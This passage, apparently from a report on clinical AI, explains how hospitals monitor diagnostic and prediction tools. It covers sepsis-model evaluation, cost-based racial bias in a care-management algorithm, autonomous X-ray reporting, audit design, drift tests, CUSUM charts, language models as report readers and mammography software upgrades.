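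The new version also gives some patients no reliable score before they meet the sepsis criteria. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count. The study excluded these patients. If they count as misses, the share of sepsis cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

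These evaluations are a form of system-level monitoring, and their results depend heavily on the method. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version in shadow mode (with its outputs hidden from clinicians) for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used.

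Measured performance depends even more on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged it by the predictions made throughout the stay, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. The second count is closer to what ward staff would experience. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, so other hospitals may do better.

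A live tool can also distort the data used to evaluate it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can help make its own prediction look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the recorded rate of sepsis in their study did not change when the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

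### The care-management algorithm

The sepsis model's failures became visible once someone counted them, but a bias can be harder to find because a hospital may count the wrong thing. American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes that give people with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm used by a large academic hospital. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, their doctor received information about them and decided whether to enrol them.

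The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. At the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, the share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

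Doctors' review of the scores barely reduced the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. A doctor deciding about one Black patient could see her illnesses, but not that White patients with the same score were generally healthier.

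Careless monitoring would also have missed the bias, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. A dashboard that compared predicted with actual costs would have shown nothing wrong. The researchers found the bias because they could compare the scores with patients' diagnoses and test results. The manufacturer then confirmed the finding by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. The excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84% when the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, a repair no hospital could have made by reviewing scores.

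Finding such a bias may not always take a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for choosing the least biased outcome to predict on a sample of 1,024 patients from the same kind of data. But someone still has to suspect that cost is a poor measure of need and collect data on an alternative.

### What monitoring cannot do

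If the collapsed-lung tool's sensitivity falls to 80%, about one extra patient a week waits in the ordinary queue. By the time of a quarterly audit, about 12 extra patients would have waited. Only a radiologist opening their X-rays could help those patients, and opening them earlier would help more.

Rare errors are a bigger problem for monitoring. Suppose a fault makes the tool miss a life-threatening collapsed lung once in 50,000 X-rays. The hospital would encounter it about once a year, too rarely to show up as a trend. Monitoring would record the error as one miss among fifty, if at all, and probably after the patient had been harmed. Other hospitals' experience might reveal the fault earlier, but only after it had affected a patient at one of them.

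A tool can perform well on average and still miss a condition in an individual patient. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency-department sample in which 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the tool found three. A negative result was correct 99.7% of the time, mainly because the condition was so rare. Detecting the fourth case required someone to look at that patient's X-ray.

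Some facts about a patient never reach the tool or the dashboard. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan even if his X-ray looks normal. An audit would score the tool's output as correct because it describes the image correctly, and only someone who knows the patient's history can see that a normal X-ray is not enough.

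### How each depends on the other

Reviewers' corrections are often the easiest monitoring data to collect. When a radiologist reports a collapsed lung on an X-ray the tool didn't flag, she helps the patient and also creates a record that the tool missed it. The hospital can collect thousands of such comparisons without asking anyone to read an X-ray twice.

But cases missing from the radiologists' reports inflate the tool's measured sensitivity, so poor review can hide a decline. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so the tool flags 400 of 500 collapsed lungs, but radiologists have come to trust it and overlook 30 of the 100 it misses (automation bias). Their reports then contain 470 cases. Measured against these reports, the tool's sensitivity is 400 / 470, or 85%, which hides half of the decline. An independent second reading of a sample would reveal both the decline and the inattention.

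Monitoring is also the only way to find out whether review works across a hospital. No single doctor in the care-management programme could have known that her decisions and her colleagues' together barely reduced the bias. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States, recommends tracking whether clinicians use a tool and act on it, as well as its accuracy and its effect on patients. It describes a model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The model's AUC met the usual standard, but the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct and learned that fewer than half were. When so many flags are wrong, staff may start to ignore the correct ones too.

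This monitoring is often slow. According to IHI, most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because nobody yet sells a ready-made system that tracks performance continuously and breaks it down by patient group.

### Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays

Some tools do part of the work without anyone reviewing their outputs. Oxipit's ChestLink reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, and was the first tool with European certification to do so. Nash and colleagues explain that British law currently prohibits this, because a human operator has to sign off each report. Such tools are attractive in a country that is short of radiologists. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which tools classified an average of 42% of X-rays as normal. The pooled sensitivity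 for abnormal X-rays was 97.8%.

The share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal depends on how common abnormalities are among the patients, as well as on the tool's sensitivity. By the review's figures, a tool used in visa screening in the United Arab Emirates had a sensitivity of 96.2%, and about one in 1,250 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. ChestLink had a higher sensitivity, 99.1%, in a Danish study of hospital patients, but about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. Radiologists might not have done better. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, ChestLink identified 99.8% of critically abnormal X-rays in the Danish study, while the radiologists' reports identified 93.5%.

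Once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, they no longer correct the tool's mistakes on them. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays, because staff report too few device problems for a hospital to rely on incident reports. Including some normal X-rays in their lists may also keep radiologists in practice at recognising what normal looks like.

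If a hospital using the collapsed-lung tool had radiologists read only a random 10% of the unflagged X-rays, or about 4,700 a year, they would find about five misses in a normal year and about ten if sensitivity fell to 80%. The tool's intended purpose would not allow this, but the example shows how much information sampling loses. Radiologists who read all the unflagged X-rays would find 50 and 100 misses, so the hospital would notice the fall much sooner. Sampling can replace output review as a source of data, but not as protection for each patient, because about 90 of the 100 missed patients would not get a second look.

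The evaluation of the lung-clot tool covered only 2.2% of the scans that the tool marked negative, because reviewing them all was not feasible, and by its own account it may have undercounted the misses. Hospitals will be tempted to review an even smaller share.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a gradual start in three stages: a test on the hospital's past X-rays, a period in which staff check the tool's preliminary reports, and then autonomous reporting. The supervised period helps because it gives the hospital a baseline with which to compare its later samples.

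Autonomous reporting has also reached breast screening. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the German company Vara has European certification for a tool that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says that its monitoring system tracks the mammography machines and daily performance signals at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if a signal moves outside set limits. This design is sensible because monitoring can restore output review without waiting for a committee. It should work well when a new machine suddenly changes the images. But a slight rise in missed cancers might not affect any daily signal, and could go unnoticed until the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

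### Failures and how to detect them

The times below are rough estimates for a hospital like the hypothetical one, and they assume that it collects the data listed.

| Failure | Which oversight detects it | How soon | From what data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error in one output | Output review | Minutes to hours, usually before anyone acts | The image, the notes and the patient |
| Correct output that is not enough for this patient | Output review | During the patient's care | History, symptoms and examination |
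| Rare, grave error | Output review, if the clinician recognises it; monitoring only afterwards | Before harm, or after an incident | The individual case; incident reports from many hospitals |
| Small rise in misses | Monitoring | Months | Flags compared with reports across all radiologists |
| Sudden rise in false alarms | Both, though monitoring can measure it | Days to weeks | Daily number of flags and the share that clinicians reject |
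| Outputs never produced | Monitoring | A day for a complete failure, longer for a partial one | Number of eligible cases compared with number processed |
| Worse performance for one group | Monitoring, if it uses a fair measure of the right answer | Months to years | Results by group, pooled across hospitals for small groups |
| Same error at many hospitals | Post-market surveillance by the manufacturer, or comparison between hospitals | Weeks to months | Alerts, errors and incidents from many sites |
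| Careless output review | Monitoring | Weeks to months | Rates of acceptance and editing, plus independent checks of a sample |
| Error that both tool and reviewer miss | Neither at the time; monitoring later, if it follows patients up | Months to years | Later scans, pathology and patient outcomes |

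## Measuring a tool's performance over time

Monitoring AI tools is still new to many hospitals. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Monitoring was at an early stage because most of the interviewees' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common method was to compare the tool's results with radiology reports by hand. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, has recently begun to focus more closely on monitoring. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found wide support for monitoring, but no standard methods or thresholds for action.

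The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a four-step programme: list the tools in use, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act when a problem appears. The list should give each tool's manufacturer, name and current version, and the years the hospital installed the tool and that version. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether a change in results began with a change in the software.

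### Choosing measures and setting a baseline

The College takes its three headings of people, process and product from a 2025 paper by Geraldine Dean and colleagues. For the hypothetical collapsed-lung tool, a short set of measures could look like this:

| Area | Measure | Normal value | Reference answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Share of eligible X-rays that the tool processes | Close to 100% | None |
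| People | Time from flag to radiologist's report | Whatever the first weeks of use show | None |
| Product | Share of X-rays flagged | 5.9% | None |
| Product | Positive predictive value | 15% | For flagged X-rays |
| Product | Sensitivity | 90% | For X-rays with and without flags |

The first three take little work, and a computer can update them every day. The last two are better measures of whether the tool is right, but somebody has to establish what each X-ray really showed. The College lets each hospital decide how often to audit, how large the audits should be and what thresholds should trigger action, in proportion to the risk. A hospital should set the thresholds before it sees any results, because it is easy to explain away a bad figure afterwards.

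Every measure needs a baseline, and the manufacturer's published figures are a poor one. AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* reports on a 2024 project in which Emory University researchers checked a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs, using 8,966 scans from 2023. The tool's sensitivity was 80.3%, compared with 93% in the manufacturer's FDA filings. If Emory had used 93% as its baseline, it might have concluded that the tool was deteriorating, even though the tool may never have reached 93% there.

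A hospital can measure its own baseline by first running the tool in shadow mode. The hypothetical hospital sees nearly ten collapsed lungs a week, so ten weeks would give it about 100 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. That estimate is rather imprecise, but a longer trial would delay a tool that might help patients. The hospital can refine the estimate during the first months of live use, provided nothing else changes.

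### The Royal College's audit of a collapsed-lung tool

The College's example audit is of a tool like the hypothetical one. The hospital audits the tool while it runs in shadow mode, and again once clinicians can see its flags.

In the simple version, a reviewer checks the image and report for every X-ray that the tool flagged in a set period, then calculates the positive predictive value. She also checks whether emergency staff had recognised each collapsed lung before the radiologist's report, because a flag is more useful when they had not. At the hypothetical hospital, one month's audit would cover about 244 flagged X-rays, of which 37 or 38 would show a collapsed lung. This version cannot find collapsed lungs that the tool missed, because it includes only flagged X-rays.

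In the in-depth version, software searches all the reports for mentions of a pneumothorax, leaves out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the rest with the tool's flags. Ideally, an expert radiologist then settles each disagreement. At the hypothetical hospital, more than 4,000 X-rays a month would produce about 210 disagreements, nearly all of them false alarms.

In shadow mode, the audit can also estimate how much the tool might add to what the radiologists find. The College's "enhanced detection rate" is the number of cases that the tool flagged and the original report missed, divided by all confirmed cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reports overlook 20 of 500 collapsed lungs and the tool catches five of the 20. The audit then confirms 485 cases, which leaves out the 15 that both missed, and the rate is 5 / 485, or about 1%.

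The College gives the example of a hospital where the rate of disagreement between the tool and radiologists on pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The hospital could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. How worrying the rise is depends on the size of the audits. An increase from 3 to 8 disagreements in audits of 100 cases each could easily be chance, but an increase from 12 to 32 in audits of 400 each is very unlikely to be due to chance.

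Which X-rays the hospital counts also matters. The hypothetical tool is normally wrong on 5.05% of all 50,000 X-rays, with 2,475 false alarms and 50 misses. If the misses doubled to 100, the error rate would rise only to 5.15%. A hospital that tracked only the overall error rate would therefore overlook a serious fall in sensitivity.

Asking radiologists to press an "agree" or "disagree" button may give inaccurate results, though it looks easier than an audit. *How to monitor AI in radiology*, an article by the supplier deepc, describes work by Dean's team in which the button showed 70% agreement when the true figure was 100%.

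### Late and missing reference answers

For most chest X-rays, a radiologist's report provides a reference answer soon after the image is taken, but other reference answers arrive much later. A prediction of readmission within 90 days takes at least 90 days to check. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results or readmission within 30 days, but warn that these can be inaccurate or become less reliable over time. The care-management algorithm, which used cost to measure need, shows how much harm a poor substitute can do.

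Diagnoses that are confirmed late also bias the most recent figures. Radiologists see large lung collapses on the first X-ray, but they find some faint ones only days later, on a CT scan. The tool probably misses more of the faint ones, so its sensitivity for last week will tend to look too high until those diagnoses arrive. The hospital can avoid this by waiting a fixed time, perhaps a month, before it scores any case.

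Some of the tool's misses are never discovered, which makes its sensitivity look better than it is, as in the earlier example of radiologists who trusted the tool too much. The error may grow if doctors order CT scans mainly for patients whom the tool has flagged. Waiting longer won't reveal these misses, so the hospital has to have a second radiologist read a random sample of X-rays, regardless of the tool's output or the original report.

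### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

A tool that predicts future events creates a different problem, because staff may prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a tool flags ward patients who may soon need intensive care. Without any warning, 50 patients a year would need intensive care. The tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff treat the flagged patients early and keep 20 of the 40 out of intensive care.

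The records now show 30 patients who went to intensive care, 20 of whom the tool had flagged. Its measured sensitivity has fallen to 67% and its positive predictive value to 20%, although its predictions are as good as before and it has helped 20 people. Retraining the tool on these records would make it worse, because the patients whom treatment saved would be counted as never having been in danger. The sepsis alerts described earlier can make a tool's measured performance look better than it is, when the tests and drugs they prompt make a false prediction look correct.

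No method fully separates a tool's accuracy from the effects of staff acting on its alerts. Figures from shadow mode avoid this problem because nobody acted on the outputs, but they go out of date. The hospital can record what staff did after each flag and analyse treated and untreated patients separately, but the treated patients will usually have been sicker. It can also track how many patients need intensive care, the outcome it cares about most, but many things besides the tool affect that number. Withholding a random share of the alerts would give the least biased comparison, but it would also deny some patients a warning that might help them, so a hospital should do it only as an approved trial.

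### Language models as auditors

Matching flags with thousands of written reports takes a lot of time, but a large language model can do much of the reading. According to deepc, extracting the findings took Dean's team 3 days with a language model, compared with 64 days without one. The Emory researchers also used a language model to obtain their reference answers from radiology reports. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that language models offer a scalable way to evaluate such AI detection tools.

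Language models differ in how well they read reports. Flanders (2025), in *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate*, had five of them read reports to check a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. He measured their agreement with kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement among the models ranged from 0.1 to 0.79, and the smallest model did substantially worse than the rest. The consensus of all five had a kappa of 0.68 against a human review of 390 reports, which rose to 0.75 when he removed the two weakest models. The tool scored about the same whether he used either consensus or the single best model, so a hospital might do as well with one good model as with several combined. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) offers more support for combining models, reporting that a group of open-source models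 matched or beat commercial ones.

When a disease is rare, even a very accurate language model can distort a tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose the model recognises every report of a collapsed lung at the hypothetical hospital but misreads one in 1,000 of the other 49,500 reports as positive. That adds about 50 false cases, of which the tool will have flagged only two or three. The tool's measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 82%, which looks much like the real decline the hospital is trying to detect. If the model misreads one report in 100, measured sensitivity falls to 48%. A person therefore has to check the apparent misses before anyone acts on them.

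The Royal College of Radiologists accepts some inaccuracy in automated reading if the aim is to detect change and the method stays the same. But language models can change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. A hospital can avoid some of this change by running a fixed version on its own computers, as Emory did. If it switches to a newer model, it should have both versions read the same old reports to adjust the baseline.

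The most serious weakness is that a language model reading a report cannot detect what the radiologist overlooked. If the tool and the report both miss a collapsed lung, the language model will record that they agree, and so will all five models if five are used. Similar models may also misread the same unusual phrase. Fang and colleagues' monitoring system avoids the first problem by examining the scans, but all five of its models sometimes repeated the tool's error. Only a second reading of randomly chosen images, or later evidence about the patients, can show how common such shared errors are.

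Two studies from November 2026 tested whether language models can find flaws in clinical prediction models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* planted flaws in the outputs of models trained on real patient data. The language model could see only the predictions, and it found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that a check did not confirm, so a hospital would have to test each one. *Computation, not weight access* used simulated models and found that language models with a calculation tool did about as well as well-designed scripts, so they could save a hospital the work of writing those scripts. Neither study looked for failures outside the prediction model, such as a faulty connection that sends it the wrong images, which can make even a flawless model perform badly.

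### Changed inputs and worse performance

Tracking what goes into a tool and what comes out is faster and cheaper than collecting reference answers. It can reveal problems, but it does not measure accuracy. If the collapsed-lung tool's sensitivity falls to 80%, its flags drop from 2,925 to 2,875 a year, a decrease of about one a week that nobody would notice. If the tool stays equally accurate but the new trauma unit doubles the number of collapsed-lung cases, flags rise by about 15%.

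Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for the two questions. One tests whether recent data come from the same distribution as the earlier data. The other tests whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate:

baseline performance − current performance > largest acceptable fall

The second test needs reference answers for both periods. Tests that compare only the inputs do not.

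Data can drift without much change in a model's performance, as an early study with real data shows. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. It tracked how well a model identified 14 findings, and separately tested whether the images and the model's outputs had changed. The model's AUC stayed fairly stable through the first wave. The drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

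The stable AUC is only partly reassuring. It was an average over 14 findings, so the model could have become worse at one of them without changing the average much. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings reacted more than the averages did. Their test for drift also needed large samples. With 500 images it never detected an artificial rise in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it detected one only when the rise reached 40%. The hypothetical hospital would need about a month to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

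Some changes in the inputs do lower performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests (BNP and D-dimer). The model had become worse for several groups of patients, and its AUC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. The monitoring system detected the changes in both tests without knowing which patients had died. It found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects damage to the heart, with a more sensitive one. Staff would have struggled to predict that how often doctors ordered tests would matter more than a new test. The researchers simulated the monitoring on old records, so the study does not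 show whether a hospital would have reacted in time.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a detectable change can be harmless. The researchers altered the internal data of two chest X-ray models in a way that mathematically could not affect the outputs. A monitor of the internal data raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or brightening them, the internal monitor raised alarms in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. Neither model reached the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, so these rates are weak evidence about tools in use. The six earlier alarms were false regardless of the models' accuracy, because the outputs had not changed.

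Performance can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. Under a new guideline, very small collapsed lungs that radiologists used to leave out of their reports might need attention. The X-rays and the tool's flags would look the same, but the tool would have more misses. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer, and comparing old images with new ones cannot reveal it. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* gives the example of a tool that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms and drifts when a new variant causes different symptoms. A hospital should therefore check performance on a fixed schedule, even if its tests for changed inputs find nothing.

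Monitoring also requires a performance measure that would reveal the problem. Risk models can keep ranking patients correctly while their predicted risks become wrong. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predict kidney injury, in which the models' ability to rank patients stayed stable over nine years while the predicted risks drifted away from the true rates. The AUC would not show this drift, because it depends only on the ranking. But if doctors start treatment whenever the predicted risk passes 20%, the drift will lead them to treat too many or too few patients.

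### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the collapsed-lung tool's miss rate has risen from 10% to 20%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it has happened. The usual approximation, which treats the miss rate as normally distributed, gives the number of confirmed collapsed lungs it must check:

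n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The two square roots describe how much results vary by chance at each miss rate, and the denominator is the size of the rise. Among 69 cases, the hospital would expect about 7 misses normally and 14 after the rise. Because misses come in whole numbers, the actual rates differ slightly from 5% and 80%. If the hospital raises the alarm at 12 misses, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the rise.

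If the hospital checks all 500 of its collapsed-lung cases each year, it reaches 69 cases in about seven weeks. If it checks a random 5% of its X-rays, it finds only 25 cases a year and needs nearly three years. By then the tool would have missed well over 100 extra cases. This is a strong argument for the College's in-depth audit, which uses every report that mentions a collapsed lung. A random sample is far too slow to be the main way of detecting a decline in performance, but it is still worth having because it can reveal cases that the reports leave out.

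Smaller changes take many more cases to detect. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the hospital needs about 250 cases, or six months of complete checking. This calculation assumes that the hospital knows the original miss rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a baseline sample of the same size, it needs about 157 cases in each sample to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. Changes are even harder to detect in small groups of patients, which may have only a few cases a year.

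### Control charts and the cumulative sum

A single test after 69 cases suits an audit, but a hospital that monitors continuously needs a method that can use new results as they arrive. The simplest is a control chart, which plots a measure at regular intervals between an upper and a lower limit. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average, so chance alone rarely puts a point outside them. The collapsed-lung tool raises about 56 flags a week, which gives limits of roughly 34 and 78. If a new X-ray machine doubled the false alarms, flags would rise to about 104 a week, immediately crossing the upper limit. Control charts can also track the images themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a 2024 simulation, with 100 images a day for two months, in which such a method detected a change from adults'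 to children's chest X-rays.

A basic control chart is much worse at detecting a moderate rise in rare events. The tool misses about four of the hospital's roughly 42 collapsed lungs each month, and the chart's upper limit is ten misses. If the miss rate doubles, the average rises to eight, but only about one month in five exceeds the limit. Several months of seven or eight misses would be strong evidence of a problem, but this chart signals only when a single month exceeds the limit.

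The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by carrying evidence forward from case to case. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero and changes with each confirmed collapsed lung:

S = max(0, previous S + score)

To test for a miss rate of 20% against one of 10%, the hospital adds 0.69 for each miss and subtracts 0.12 for each detection. Each score is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the result's probability at a 20% miss rate divided by its probability at 10%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, and ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69. A detection is common at both rates and only slightly less likely at the higher one, so its score is closer to zero, at ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12.

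If the first case is a miss, S rises to 0.69. Three detections bring it down to 0.33, and a second miss takes it up to 1.02. About six detections cancel one miss. At the normal miss rate there are nine detections for each miss, so S keeps returning to zero. At a 20% miss rate there are only four, so S tends to climb. S can never go below zero; otherwise, a year of good results could build up a large negative total, and a real decline would take months to cancel it.

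The hospital raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it would detect a rise to 20% after about 50 cases on average, or five weeks if it checks every case, but it would have about one false alarm a year. A threshold of 5 would cut false alarms to fewer than one every five years, but detecting the rise would take about ten weeks. For a tool that only reorders a reading list, getting the warning five weeks earlier seems worth one unnecessary investigation a year.

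The chart is less good at detecting changes it was not designed for. If the miss rate rises to 15%, S increases by only 0.004 per case on average, so the alarm depends largely on a chance run of misses. A hospital that wants to detect such a rise can run a second chart with different scores. Late confirmation also causes difficulty, because the hospital should add cases in the order the patients had their X-rays. If it adds quickly confirmed cases first, S may stay low for weeks and then jump.

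### False alarms from repeated testing

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that tests one measure every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the tool never changes. If it tests ten measures every month, it should expect six false alarms a year. Dividing the results by age, sex, scanner and hospital site adds more tests. In the COVID-19 study, Kore and colleagues made no correction for multiple comparisons, so a hospital that ran the same test every day should expect some alarms by chance.

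Staff would learn to ignore monitoring that raised too many false alarms, just as clinicians learn to ignore a tool that often gives false warnings. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the expected share of false alarms across many tests and remain valid however often the hospital looks at the data. A small department could use simpler rules, such as letting only three or four measures trigger an investigation and treating the others as background information. It could also confirm an alarm on new cases before changing anything, which would cut the chance of acting on a false alarm from 5% to 0.25%. But confirming a fall in sensitivity this way could take another seven weeks, so it suits minor problems better than dangerous ones.

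### Investigating an alarm

An investigation should begin by checking the measurement, since a change in the data is often easier to rule out than a fault in the tool. The radiologists may have adopted a new report template that the keyword search cannot parse, or the language model may have changed. Someone should open the images behind the apparent misses and check whether each shows a collapsed lung.

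If the misses are real, the next job is to see what they have in common. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to compare scanners and image-processing software, look for changes in referrals and patients, and check whether the tool keeps missing the same type of abnormality. Suppose that 8 of 12 misses came from new X-ray machines that take only 30% of the hospital's X-rays. Chance alone would produce so many only about once in 100 times. That is a good lead but not proof, because an investigator who compares machines, sites, shifts and age groups will probably find some odd pattern in any dozen cases. She should check whether the next few misses also come from the new machines. (Planned tests around a change of software or equipment, which could have caught this problem earlier, are a separate task.)

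The College also advises hospitals to discuss errors at their regular learning meetings, share audit results with other hospitals and ask the manufacturer about any change in performance. The manufacturer may need to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the tool. Other hospitals may have the same machines, and if their results are normal, the change is more likely to have a local cause, such as a setting that the installer chose.

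While the hospital reviews the problem, the College suggests extra sampling, closer monitoring or temporary suspension of the tool. A simpler precaution for the collapsed-lung tool is also possible. Radiologists could read X-rays from the new machines in order of arrival, ahead of other routine work, and keep using the tool's flags for X-rays from the other machines.

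## Checking a tool after software and equipment updates

The hospital in the last example suspected its new X-ray machines only after the tool had missed a dozen collapsed lungs. It knew the machines were coming and could have tested the tool on their images first. Most changes that disrupt an AI tool come with some warning, but the warning may not reach the person who monitors the tool. The manufacturer knows when it will release a new version. The radiology department knows when an engineer will upgrade a scanner that supplies the tool's images, but may not think to pass this on. If a scribe or summariser runs on a general-purpose language model, the company that supplies the model can change it without the hospital knowing.

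### An upgrade to the mammography machines

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that used an AI tool to recommend which women to recall for more tests. After a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines, the tool's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all examinations, although the tool itself had not changed. Resetting its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, brought the rate back down.

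The case comes from a study of 55,916 past examinations at a Scottish screening service, so the tool's errors did not affect any woman's care. The results are more complicated than the College's summary suggests. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, the tool would have recalled 48% of the women, but only 18% of the examinations took place after the upgrade, so the upgrade cannot explain most of that figure. The preset threshold did not suit these machines. The effect of the upgrade became clear only when the researchers applied a local threshold. Monthly recall rates were then 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, while the first human reader's rate barely changed.

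With separate thresholds for the old and new machine software, the tool would have recalled 13% of the women. The College calls this in line with clinical expectations, but the first human reader recalled only 5.4%. The tool also missed more cancers at these higher thresholds, flagging 277 of the 303 that screening had found, compared with 298 at the preset threshold.

A control chart would show a change this large within a day or two, since the tool would recall about 30 of every 100 women instead of about 11. Resetting the threshold takes much longer because it requires known cancers imaged with the new software, and the researchers had to find 35 extra ones. Screening at this service found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so a site with no such cases would have to screen more than 4,000 women to collect 35. It might have to work without the tool until then.

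Such upgrades are common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British mammography systems of seven models. Each model had between two and seven versions of its control software in use, and one screening unit had image processing that the audit found nowhere else. The audit did not run any AI tools on the images, so it shows how much the inputs vary but not how much harm this does. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025), a study of ultrasound, found that some AI models worked across old and new imaging software and others did not.

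Equipment changes are hard to test because a hospital cannot X-ray patients twice just to compare two machines. It could reprocess old images with the new software, but Mackenzie and colleagues note that hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed data for long. Medical physicists image a standard test object on each machine, though the software may treat plastic differently from breast tissue. A better option is to upgrade one machine first and compare the tool's flags on its images with those on images from the other machines over the same weeks. The Scottish service upgraded four machines at different times, and the tool's recall rate jumped on each one after its own upgrade, so the upgrades were clearly the cause.

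The hospital also needs to know when an upgrade has happened. Every image file has a header that records the machine's software version, which the Scottish researchers used to trace the jump. A simple program could read the headers each night and alert someone when the version changes, even if the engineer forgot to mention it.

### Updates to the tool itself

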